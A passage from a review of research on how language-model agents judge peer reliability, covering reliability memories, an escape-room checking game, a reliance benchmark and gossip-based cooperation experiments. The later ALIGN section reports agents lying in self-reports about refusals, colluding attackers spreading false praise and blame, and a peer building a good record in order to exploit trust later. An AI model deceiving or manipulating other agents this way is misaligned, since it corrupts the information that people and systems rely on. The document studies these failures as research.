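| | Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the 4-billion-parameter model beat one of 30 billion, by 90.0% to 81.1% on MMLU-Pro, but only the smaller model was given a history. With the same history and method, the larger model scored 92.2% without any extra training. Training contributed little to the smaller model's MMLU-Pro score, since its untrained version also reached 90.0%, but it raised the GPQA score from 57.5% to 70.0%.

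Frontier models of the time came close to perfect scores in some adversarial tests. With answers only, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 90.0% to 100% on GPQA, a gain of four questions on a test of only 40. The set-up also made high scores easier to reach, because an agent that identified the reliable peer could get every question right by copying it.

In the natural version, the gains for frontier models were small and inconsistent, and Gemini 3 Pro's GPQA score fell from 90.0% to 85.0% in the answers-only condition. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Gemini 3 Flash, the strong peer, had much the same knowledge as Gemini 3 Pro, in which case an accurate estimate of the peer would help little.

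Models also did not fully use good profiles. In the adversarial MMLU-Pro test, the trained Qwen 3-4B named the reliable peer 98.9% of the time. If it had always copied the answer of the peer it named, it would have scored 98.9%, but it scored 90.0%.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* reports a similar gap in repeated negotiations among five parties, one of which secretly wants no deal. The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but without instructions on how to use this knowledge, they did not reach deals significantly more often than agents without trust scores. Instructions raised the deal rate by up to 23 percentage points. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) likewise found that memory of peers changed whom agents asked for help but did not detectably improve their answers.

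Giving a model more accurate probabilities may not be enough to correct its errors. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models the exact probabilities of a partner's possible states in 24 scenarios. This corrected four of GPT-6 Luna's six errors but caused three new ones. It corrected six of Claude Haiku 4.5's eight errors but caused five new ones.

### When a reliable peer turns wrong

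A model that uses the record can lose more accuracy when the record stops being a good guide. Zhou and colleagues repeated the swapped test with Epistemic Context Learning, and this time accuracy fell sharply. With answers only and a free-form profile, Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 96.7% to 46.7% on MMLU-Pro and from 95.0% to 50.0% on GPQA. Working alone, it scored 85.6% on MMLU-Pro and 90.0% on GPQA.

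They present the drop as evidence that the model is using its profile, which seems right. The drop also means the profile led the model to give up many answers it would have got right on its own. GPT-5-mini's score fell less, from 85.6% to 81.1% on MMLU-Pro, but the profile had raised it by only 1.2 points in the normal test.

Whether the profile is worth using depends on how often such swaps happen. Without history, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.4% on MMLU-Pro whether or not the peers had swapped. The profile therefore raised accuracy by 12.3 points in normal conditions and lowered it by 37.7 after a swap. Using it improves average accuracy if swaps affect less than 12.3/(12.3 + 37.7), or about 25%, of questions. On GPQA, the same calculation gives about 17%. A peer that fails at random one time in ten would still be worth following. However, a better average does not protect against a peer that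 behaves well until an important question comes up.

When all four peers were wrong on GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5% without history and 47.5% with a free-form profile. Zhou and colleagues also had the model work out its own answer first and added this reasoning to the second step. This improved accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons where all peers were wrong, but Gemini 3 Flash still reached only 55.0% on GPQA.

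One problem with ranking peers is that someone always comes top, even when none of them is worth following. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) added the option of ignoring every adviser. Its program estimates how likely each adviser is to be right on questions like the current one, and how likely the model is to be right without advice. It updates both estimates whenever somebody verifies the answers.

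Let T be the estimated reliability of the best current adviser and κ the model's chance of being right alone. Let ρ be its accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. The program learns ρ and δ from past results. The expected accuracy with advice is then

Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ).

The model consults its advisers if this is at least κ. When good advice helps and bad advice hurts, the condition becomes

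T ≥ δ / (ρ + δ − κ).

The more accurate a model is alone, the better its adviser must be for consulting to be worthwhile. If ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.2, a model that is right 60% of the time alone should consult when T is at least 0.4, while one that is right 80% of the time alone should consult only when T is at least 0.67.

Feng and colleagues tested this by replacing a growing share of the advice with fluent wrong answers. On the harder tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 66.5% alone.

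| Share of advice replaced | Consulting with no reliability memory | BaRe-Mem | Questions on which BaRe-Mem consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

A version that weighted the advisers by reliability, but always had to consult them, eventually did worse than the model alone. The option to ignore all the advisers was therefore necessary, at least on these tasks. The method needs verified answers, but feedback on less than 1% of the questions (fewer than about 170) was enough to produce a clear improvement.

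Verified feedback also lets an agent notice that a peer has changed. *Σ-Mem* gradually reduces the influence of old results. When the history clearly favoured a new peer, this raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 63.9% to 75.5%. When half the history favoured the old peer and half the new one, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 63.2%, and three of the other four models also got worse. During such a change, an agent may do better to rely on the current answers. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recommends giving older results less weight when a source may have changed, for example after a model update, and continuing to send some work to every source to detect improvements.

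### Histories that nobody has checked

Epistemic Context Learning takes the history as given. If someone forges the transcript, the first step will base its profile on the forgery, and the second step will have no transcript to check the profile against. An accurate transcript can also mislead if a peer has built a good record to exploit it, as the sellers of the fake painting on eBay did. Two correct answers might be enough to build such a record, since a history of only two rounds raised the trained Qwen 3-4B's score from 78.9% to 87.8% in the adversarial MMLU-Pro test with reasoning visible.

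The history also doesn't have to record which peers were right. Each entry in Zhou and colleagues' printed sample gives a question, the answer options and each peer's choice, but doesn't mark which choices were correct. TRAVOS compares reports with later outcomes, but in Epistemic Context Learning the model has to judge the old answers itself. This may be why two small models so often failed to identify the reliable peer on GPQA.

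A model that marks its peers against its own answers will favour those that agree with it. Suppose a model would get 60% of the past questions right. One peer is a copy that always gives the same answer. Another is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. With many answer options, the better peer will agree with the model only about 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9), so the model will rate the copy as perfect and the better peer as mediocre. Zhou and colleagues' tests don't measure this effect. In the adversarial version, the unreliable peers were wrong on every question, so any model that knew some of the answers could easily recognise them.

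### Trust that follows agreement

Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues looked for this effect directly in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), using questions with no agreed answer. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna for its opinion on 20 uncontroversial themes, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. They then repeated this opinion in the prompt and told the model that it held the view either firmly or tentatively.

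Next, the model read two to five earlier statements by another agent, only some of which agreed with the model's opinion. It estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the agent's judgement on the theme was sound. Caticha and colleagues then repeated the question with one more message from the agent, which either strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with the model. The prompts never said whether the agent was reliable.

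Their theory, like Noor and Yang's model of self-confirming trust, predicts that agreement raises trust and disagreement lowers it. The size of the change depends on how sure the model is of its opinion and how much it already trusts the agent. When a trusted agent disagrees, the less certain belief should change more, so the model should mostly lower its trust if it is sure of its opinion and mostly revise its opinion if it is not. The model did rate agents as more reliable for sharing its opinion. Over 712 measurements, its ratings moved in the predicted direction 86.0% of the time, and the actual and predicted changes had a correlation of 0.85.

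This result is limited evidence of misplaced trust, because the model had to say whether the agent's judgement was sound *on this theme*, and anyone who holds an opinion will tend to call the same opinion sound in others. A better test would measure whether the model then believes the agent on an unrelated subject. Because the themes have no correct answers, the experiment also can't show whether the changes in trust were too large. It covers only one model, at low reasoning effort.

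In a companion experiment, Caticha and colleagues told the same model its adviser's track record. The model had to judge which of two invented places or objects a set of historical records favoured, after hearing from an analyst who had answered 0, 4, 10, 16 or 20 of the last 20 questions correctly. They measured the analyst's influence by how much contrary evidence it took to reverse the model's answer. In 94.7% of 550 cases, the model's opinion moved in the direction the theory predicts, towards an analyst with a good track record and away from one with a bad track record. The small models in the swapped test mostly ignored what they could have learned from the history, but they had to work out the track record from unmarked answers, whereas the prompt in this experiment stated it.

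Agreement can become self-reinforcing when many agents use it to judge one another. Caticha and colleagues simulated populations of 400 learners that followed their theoretical rule. The learners were small mathematical models, not language models, and began with random opinions and random levels of trust. Each came to trust those it agreed with, learned from those it trusted and moved away from the opinions of those it distrusted. The populations split into two camps, each trusting its own members and distrusting the other. The learners' initial differences were enough to cause this split, without the kind of misperception that made Ash, Birch and Cedar fall out in the donation game.

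In further simulations, Caticha and colleagues gave every learner one of two meaningless group labels. Some learners overestimated the agreement in messages from their own group and underestimated it in messages from the other. When this bias was strong and common enough, learners came to trust their own group more than the other, sometimes even when the two groups' opinions did not differ systematically.

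## The escape room experiment and how trust forms, breaks and recovers

The model in Caticha and colleagues' experiment could call an adviser's judgement sound without giving up or risking anything. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by what an agent spends in a game where checking a teammate's work uses up money and relying on a wrong answer can be fatal.

### Four agents and a password

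Four agents, A, B, C and D, must give a four-part password to escape from a room. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle, and each agent holds one of the puzzles. A public record lists the agents that endorse an answer to each puzzle but hides the answer itself. Every agent starts with four coins, and in each round it has three options:

- It can pass.
- It can pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it. If its answer matches the one on record, its name joins the endorsers. Otherwise the record gains a second, rival answer.
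- It can volunteer a password, choosing between rival answers by their endorsers.

A correct password frees every agent still alive, and each scores its remaining coins. A wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Dead agents score nothing.

Agents A, B and C run on the language model being tested, while D follows a script. The others aren't told when D makes a mistake, but they can infer it from rival answers to D's puzzle or from the death of a volunteer. A death shows only that some part of the password was wrong.

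Suppose C is sure of every answer except D's. If C volunteers at once, it keeps four coins if D is right and loses everything if D is wrong. If C checks D first and nobody else volunteers in that round, it has a one in four chance of dying, and otherwise it escapes with three coins. Checking yields 2.25 coins on average, so it is better than volunteering at once only if D is wrong more than 44% of the time. Without the random deaths, the threshold would be 25%.

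### The memoryless copy

Some models check often regardless of who their partners are. Without memory of earlier games, teams running on GPT-5.4-mini made 1.9 checks per game, while teams running on Gemini 2.5 Flash made 6.2. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless copy of itself, which reasons normally within a game but carries no summary from one game to the next. A dislike of spending coins would reduce checking in both versions, and remembering old answers doesn't help because the puzzles change every game. So if the version with memory checks less, the reason must be something it remembers about how earlier games went, and Chen counts the difference as trust.

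Chen also recorded the share of checks that went to D's puzzle. Models without a memory usually start with the first two puzzles and reach D's in later rounds, if at all, so this share also has to be compared with the memoryless copy's.

The total number of checks is a better measure of trust in the whole team than of trust in D. When D was always right, GPT-5.1 made 2.4 fewer checks per game than its memoryless copy, but only about 0.1 of that reduction came from D's puzzle. The rest came from the puzzles of its other teammates, which were also reliable. GPT-5.1 may have learned that the team's usual routine works while learning little about D.

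### Formation and breakage

The table gives the average number of checks per game, and the share aimed at D, in games where D's answer was right.

| Model | Checks: no memory | Checks: D always right | Checks: D wrong in game 1 | Share on D: no memory | Share on D: D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
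| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable D, the first four models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%, usually within a few games. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Chen concludes that the more capable models form trust and the smaller ones mostly don't. GPT-5.4-mini is a borderline case because it started with fewer checks and still cut them by 41%, not far below Sonnet's 58%. These results come from only five runs per model.

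In a second set of runs, D gave a wrong answer in the first game and correct ones in the next ten. Because this failure came before any trust had formed, it could only delay or prevent trust. Opus and GPT-5.1 still ended up checking less than their memoryless copies did, but more than when D had made no mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as much as its memoryless copy did.

Models also differed in which agents they checked. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D. Opus checked the whole team more, including agents that had never been wrong. Chen puts Sonnet in the same group as Opus, but one early failure did not change how much Sonnet checked or which agents it checked.

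To break established trust, Chen had D answer correctly for three games, fail in games 4 and 5, and then answer correctly again. Opus's average rose to 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet's to 2.9. Checking declined as D kept answering correctly, but for most models it hadn't returned to its lowest level by game 11. Regaining trust after failing took D longer than gaining it with a clean record.

### Adjacent and spread failures

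Chen then varied when D failed. The table gives the share of checks aimed at D, again averaged over the games where D was right.

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% |
| 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% |
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 59% | 45% |

Opus and Sonnet were more suspicious of D after failures in games 1 and 2 than after failures in games 1 and 5, even though the second schedule included a more recent failure. Both models also singled D out after the failures in games 1 and 2, so neither always spreads its suspicion across the team.

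Simply counting D's right and wrong answers predicts almost no difference between the two schedules. After eleven games, D has nine correct answers and two wrong ones either way, so the Beta estimate of its chance of being right is 10/13, or 0.77. If older games count for less, spreading out the failures should make D look slightly worse. If each game's weight falls by 10% with every later game, the estimated chance that D is wrong is 21% after failures in games 1 and 5, and 20% after failures in games 1 and 2.

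Averaging over the run slightly favours Chen's result, because an early second failure affects more of the games in the average. Under the plain count, the estimated chance of a wrong answer averages 42% for the adjacent failures and 39% for the spread ones. That 3-point gap is still much smaller than Sonnet's 33-point gap, between 57% and 24%.

Between games, each agent keeps a running summary of its partners' records rather than a tally. Chen suggests that two failures in a row are easily summarised as "D is unreliable", whereas two separate ones may look like isolated slips. Chen didn't test this, for example by giving agents a tally instead.

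Another explanation is that the agents received different evidence. They never see D's mistakes directly. In game 2 they are probably still checking D's puzzle, so they can more easily trace a mistake to D. By game 5, an agent that has begun to trust D may have stopped checking, so a volunteer may die without anyone finding out which answer was wrong.

The failures in games 4 and 5 complicate both explanations. Opus's average for that schedule is low partly because it includes three games before D had failed. But even in the last three games of the run, 39% of Opus's checks went to D, compared with 55% when the failures came in games 1 and 2. Three good games at the start seem to have protected D's standing with Opus. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with more of their checks going to D at the end when the failures came later (92% against 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% against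 21% for Gemini). A count with forgetting would predict a difference in this direction, so one account of memory may not fit all of these models.

### Deaths from indecision

GPT-5.1 had the highest score on every schedule and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest. The table's last three columns combine all the schedules on which D failed at least once, and the death rates are approximate.

| Model | Score: D always right | Score: D wrong in games 1 and 2 | Checks per game | Died from a wrong password | Died because nobody volunteered |
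|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.80 | 2.87 | 1.9 | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.39 | 2.68 | 2.7 | 4% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 2.8 | 3% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.44 | 2.38 | 2.9 | 6% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.79 | 1.92 | 3.3 | 4% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.69 | 5.6 | 1% | 56% |

Because Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents checked constantly, they almost never died from a wrong password. But an agent that spends a round checking can't volunteer in that round, and over half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents died while the team hesitated. Between the two extremes, the best policy depended on how reliable D was. Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.1 when D was reliable. When D failed twice in a row, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to second-last, while Sonnet's score dropped much less.

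Chen argues that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy when delay is harmful. That seems right, but the right amount of checking depends on the payoffs. In this game, a wrong password kills only the volunteer. If it killed the whole team, or if waiting did no harm, Gemini 2.5 Flash's caution would look better. Chen also recommends that operators log which agents check which. After an outage, operators could use the logs to find agents that are still rechecking a component that has recovered, or that have begun to distrust components that never failed.

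### The reliance benchmark

Chen's scores rank the models' policies, but they don't show whether even GPT-5.1 checked the right amount. In Chu and Huang's October 2026 benchmark, the best choice for every decision can be computed. The benchmark contains 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner, help it or take over. The prompt gives the costs and the probabilities that govern the partner's behaviour. A program works backwards from the last decision to find the expected cost of each option, accounting for the value of what the model would learn from it.

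One scenario shows how an estimate becomes outdated. A partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then a larger X job. There is a 70% chance that it is good at X, in which case it succeeds at X jobs 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds at them 30% of the time. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change alters its skill at X, making it good or bad with equal probability.

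If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises from 0.70 to 0.875. The possible change then lowers it to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725, which gives a 73.5% chance of success on the last job. A failure costs 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18. A guaranteed backup costs 3.5, so the model should delegate. If the first job fails, the same calculation gives an expected cost of 5.88, so the model should buy the backup. The Y job is irrelevant in both cases because skill at Y is independent of skill at X.

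Seven models took the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. GPT-6 Luna did so in 74.7%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 62.3% and Qwen3.8 27B, the lowest, in 56.5%. Accuracy on individual decisions was higher, ranging from 80.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.0% for Sol.

Over-checking was common here too. In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before one of them was replaced. Testing was a waste of money in 32 of these. Claude Sonnet 5 still paid for a test in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, while Sol never did.

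In one of these cases, an archive team can test a junior source for 0.30. The test would save only 0.046 by improving later decisions, so buying it raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Six of the seven models bought it. A test saves nothing if the team would use the source whatever the result. In 17 of the 32 scenarios, neither available test would have reduced later costs even if it had been free, but Sonnet 5 still paid for one in 15 of those 17.

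Sonnet 5 was much worse at learning about partners through ordinary work than through paid audits. In a route-planning scenario, two advisers each suggest a route. Reserving both routes has an immediate expected cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But reserving both reveals only whether at least one route worked, whereas relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right. This information lowers the expected cost over all three decisions from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet 5 took the immediate saving in 14 of the 15 scenarios with this structure. Seven of the 15 had a counterpart that offered a paid audit of the partner instead, and Sonnet 5 correctly bought the audit in all seven.

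The same model can therefore run too many tests and still learn too little about its partners. This is a problem for any measure that counts checks, including Chen's, because a low count may mean that the model is learning efficiently from its work or that it isn't learning at all.

Models can also react to evidence in the right direction and still choose badly. In one scenario, the cheapest contract is best after a partner succeeds, and a contract that pays for performance is best after the partner fails. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 were too cautious in both cases, choosing the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure.

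Giving the models exact probabilities of the partner's possible states fixed some of Luna's and Haiku's errors but caused new ones, and it didn't reliably help the other models either. Qwen3.8 27B seemed to gain most, going from 12 to 20 perfect scenarios out of 24, but much of this gain came from replacing answers that the scoring program couldn't accept. Of the 39 decisions where its answers with and without the probabilities were both valid, two improved. The added information didn't include the costs of the available actions, so the models still had to work out how to act on it.

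The benchmark is easier than real work in one respect, because the prompt states the rules of the partner's behaviour, which Chen's agents had to infer. Each model also ran each scenario only once, so the scores don't show how consistent its choices are.

### Stated and acted trust

It would be simpler to ask a model how much it trusts its partner. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tested whether the answer predicts behaviour. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all now old models, and paired each with a copy of itself. They tried 24 ways of building trust, including friendly small talk, prewritten conversations and instructions that described the partner as a trusted colleague. Then they measured the model's trust in three ways:

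- The model filled in a psychological questionnaire on trust in close relationships.
- It decided how much money to hand over in investment games, where the partner could return some of the profit or keep it.
- It heard an argument against its own answer to a disputed question, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its mind.

The methods that most increased the "faith" score on the questionnaire tended to raise investments of up to $1,000 the least, with a correlation of −0.54. Most of the other correlations between the questionnaire and behaviour were weak or negative. Small talk made the models easier to persuade, even though the argument was identical. On one set of questions, small talk raised the share of changed answers by about 16 to 18 percentage points on average.

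Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking models about their trust may be misleading. The correlations compare 24 methods averaged over three models, so they don't show that a particular agent reporting high trust will invest less. The baseline for persuasion was a model with no earlier conversation, so some of the effect might come from having any conversation at all. Still, a friendly partner with no record of useful work could gain influence this way, and the questionnaire would not reliably reveal it.

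The mismatch can also change between generations of models. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) first asked eight models from 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks. All eight rated the human higher on average. The models then saw ten predictions from each, with the outcomes, and bet on which would do better next. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Most of the models favoured the algorithm, sometimes even when it had the worse record.

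When Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with newer models, average ratings were close to neutral and bets usually followed the record. If anything, the models now favoured algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets. An agent that had learned to correct the older models' stated trust would therefore have corrected the newer models' wrongly.

### The trust-agreement gap

A group may fail to benefit from an agent's estimate even when the estimate is accurate and influences the agent's behaviour. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, where a deal took four of the five votes, the negotiators usually identified the saboteur among them but needed instructions to turn that knowledge into more deals.

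The study calls the lost agreement the trust-agreement gap. It is the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its current estimates and the best possible instructions for using them, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can try every instruction, but if one raises the agreement rate, the gap is at least as large as that increase.

The researchers measured this by replaying old trust scores. In one setting, agents running on Grok-4.1-Fast formed Beta scores without instructions on how to use them and reached a deal in 35.5% of games. Other agents on the same model received those scores along with instructions and reached a deal in 66.0%, so the gap was at least 30.5 points. When agents formed their own scores under the instructions, the rate rose only to 68.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Nearly all the gain therefore came from using the estimates better.

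The instructions also depended on real trust estimates. When every trust score was fixed at 0.5, agents with the same instructions agreed in 49.0% of games, close to the 45.5% for agents with no scores or instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash formed more accurate estimates than Grok in some conditions, but the instructions did not significantly change its agreement rate. Either Gemini was already using its estimates as well as it could, or these instructions did not suit it.

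The agents mostly used low trust as a reason to reject the saboteur's proposals. They seldom used it to infer that if the saboteur voted no, one more rejection would defeat the deal. In the setting with two hard bargainers (honest agents told to hold out for better terms), about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores included a near miss, in which an honest party proposed a deal that met every honest party's minimum but one hard bargainer and the saboteur voted it down. That bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive. One agent rejected a deal because it expected the saboteur and another party to vote it down anyway, but the other party voted yes, so the agent's own vote defeated the deal.

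## ALIGN and gossip among language model agents

Agents in the escape room and the repeated negotiations kept meeting the same partners and could judge them from experience. An agent that never meets anyone twice has to rely on what others tell it. In a 2007 experiment cited by Lin and colleagues, people acted on third-party reports even when the reports were noisy. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selfish language-model agents would help one another when given a public channel for gossip. The system is called ALIGN, short for Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network.

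### Actors, witnesses and audience

The main test is the donation game, where a donor who helps loses 1 point and the recipient gains 5. The donor is the actor. The recipient is the witness, which sees the donor's choice and posts a message about it. The other agents are the audience and learn of the choice only from that message, which stays in a public log for the rest of the game.

The witness picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of under 150 words. When an agent becomes the donor, its language model reads the log and the agent's private memory, which holds its past interactions and its short reflections on them. The model determines how much weight to give each message, since no formula converts the messages into a score.

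The prompt tells each agent to care only about its own long-run payoff. It also warns the donor that the recipient will publish a message that may affect how others treat the donor later. The agents therefore don't have to discover that reputation matters.

### Why gossip can make helping worthwhile

How much an agent cares about its reputation depends on its discount factor γ, the value it puts on a point next round relative to a point now. Zhu and colleagues show that cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, if

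γ ≥ c/b,

where c is the cost of helping and b the benefit. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, γ must be at least 0.2.

The reasoning relies on agents alternating between the two roles. Suppose that witnesses report truthfully and that donors help anyone who has no reported refusal. A donor that helps pays c now, receives b next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. Its total is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

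A donor that refuses saves c, but nobody helps it again and it has no reason to help anyone else, so its total is 0. Helping is at least as good as refusing when γb is at least c, where γ is the discount factor. Helping is worth 2 points in total when γ is 0.5 and loses about half a point when γ is 0.1.

Without gossip, future partners never find out about a refusal to help, so an agent always does better by refusing. Cooperation also breaks down when agents know which round is last. Nobody can punish a refusal in that round, so everyone refuses, which removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

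Gossip makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If all the other agents refuse to help regardless of what the log contains, a donor that helps loses a point and gets nothing back. Universal defection is therefore also an equilibrium, and theory alone can't predict whether a group of language models will reach that one or the cooperative one.

In the proof, witnesses also have little reason to be honest. Other agents treat a witness according to the reports about it, so telling the truth neither harms nor benefits it. The strategy in the proof also has the same flaw as image scoring, because an agent that refuses to help a known defector damages its own record. Agents can avoid this only by not counting justified refusals against the refuser, which is easier if the gossip explains why the donor refused.

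### Eight models with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues ran the game with nine agents at a time on eight models from 2024 and 2025. They told the agents either that the game was endless or that it would last exactly 36 rounds. Every game actually stopped after 36 rounds, when each pair had met once and each agent had been the donor four times. The table gives the share of donors that helped, averaged over five runs. The discount factor was 0.99 except in the last column.

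| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known end, gossip | Endless, gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
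| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Gossip raised cooperation in the endless game for all eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner matched the theory in all four conditions in the table. But at a discount factor of 0.5, where helping can still be worthwhile, it helped only 80% of the time. GPT-4o mini helped almost everyone whenever there was gossip, even in games where helping was a losing strategy, so its score of 0.99 is weak evidence that it was responding to incentives.

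Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models (the last four in the table) cooperate when it is in their interest, while chat models often cooperate even when it isn't. The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini fit the claim about reasoning models well, but Kimi-K2 still helped about half the time at a discount factor of 0.1. With gossip in the endless game, reasoning and chat models cooperated about equally on average.

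The averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B have standard errors of 0.22 and 0.24. With so few runs, errors that large mean some runs ended mostly cooperative and others mostly uncooperative, as one might expect in a game with two equilibria.

The results in other games were mixed. In a simulated market, letting buyers post reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's sellers from 11% to 99%. In an investment game, gossip raised the same model's investment from nothing to 70% of its resources, but Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite invested nothing even with gossip.

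Some of the cooperation probably comes from what the models learned in training about praise, blame and reputation, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Lin and colleagues, whose learner had no such background, describe ALIGN as a test of whether gossip can coordinate agents that are already capable.

### Defectors, colluders and false self-reports

Zhu and colleagues tested whether gossip protects a group by adding an agent that never helped and never posted. The others helped it less and less as its refusals accumulated in the log.

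Next they tried two colluding attackers, which never helped, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. That is a modest standard, because the ordinary agents could outearn the attackers and still earn much less than they would have without them.

Zhu and colleagues credit the agents' habit of checking gossip against their own experience. Since no pair meets twice, an agent can't check a report about its next partner this way. But if a donor helps an attacker who then reports that the donor refused, the donor can tell that the attacker is lying and ignore its other messages. The rest of the group has to compare the accusation with the donor's record.

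The rules of the basic game also make collusion difficult. If only recipients can post and two attackers meet only once, one can praise the other only once, while honest recipients report all the praised attacker's other refusals. An attacker with many Sybil identities would have many more chances to praise.

False reports appeared even without attackers. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor for cooperating just after the donor had refused. In another, Qwen3-235B accused a donor of defecting when it had helped, and advised others to withhold help from it. Everyone reads the same log, so such an error can turn the whole population against an innocent agent, whereas Ash's private misreading split the population.

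In a further test, donors could post their own account of what they had done, true or false, alongside the recipient's message. Zhu and colleagues report that ALIGN still promoted cooperation for most models, but cooperation fell sharply in three of the eight, from 0.94 to 0.15 for LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 0.73 to 0.22 for Kimi-K2 and from 0.69 to zero for Qwen3-235B. LLaMA 4 Maverick's self-reports were honest only 15% of the time, which suggests it lied about nearly every refusal. In one first round, Qwen3-235B reasoned that nobody had a track record yet, so later agents would not know which of two conflicting reports to believe. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner still helped every time and always told the truth.

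### Gossip reduced to one bit

Zhu and colleagues also replaced each message with a single digit, 0 or 1, much like the "good" or "bad" labels in the earlier donation-game models. In one version, they didn't tell the agents what the digits meant. In the other, they explained in the prompt that 1 was approval and 0 was a warning.

| Model | Written gossip | One bit, no agreed meaning | One bit, agreed meaning |
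|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.77 |

Cooperation fell by half when the digits had no agreed meaning. An o4-mini donor said it refused because nobody could rely on an uninterpreted signal to reward helpers. This reasoning is sound and shows how a group can end up in the equilibrium where nobody helps.

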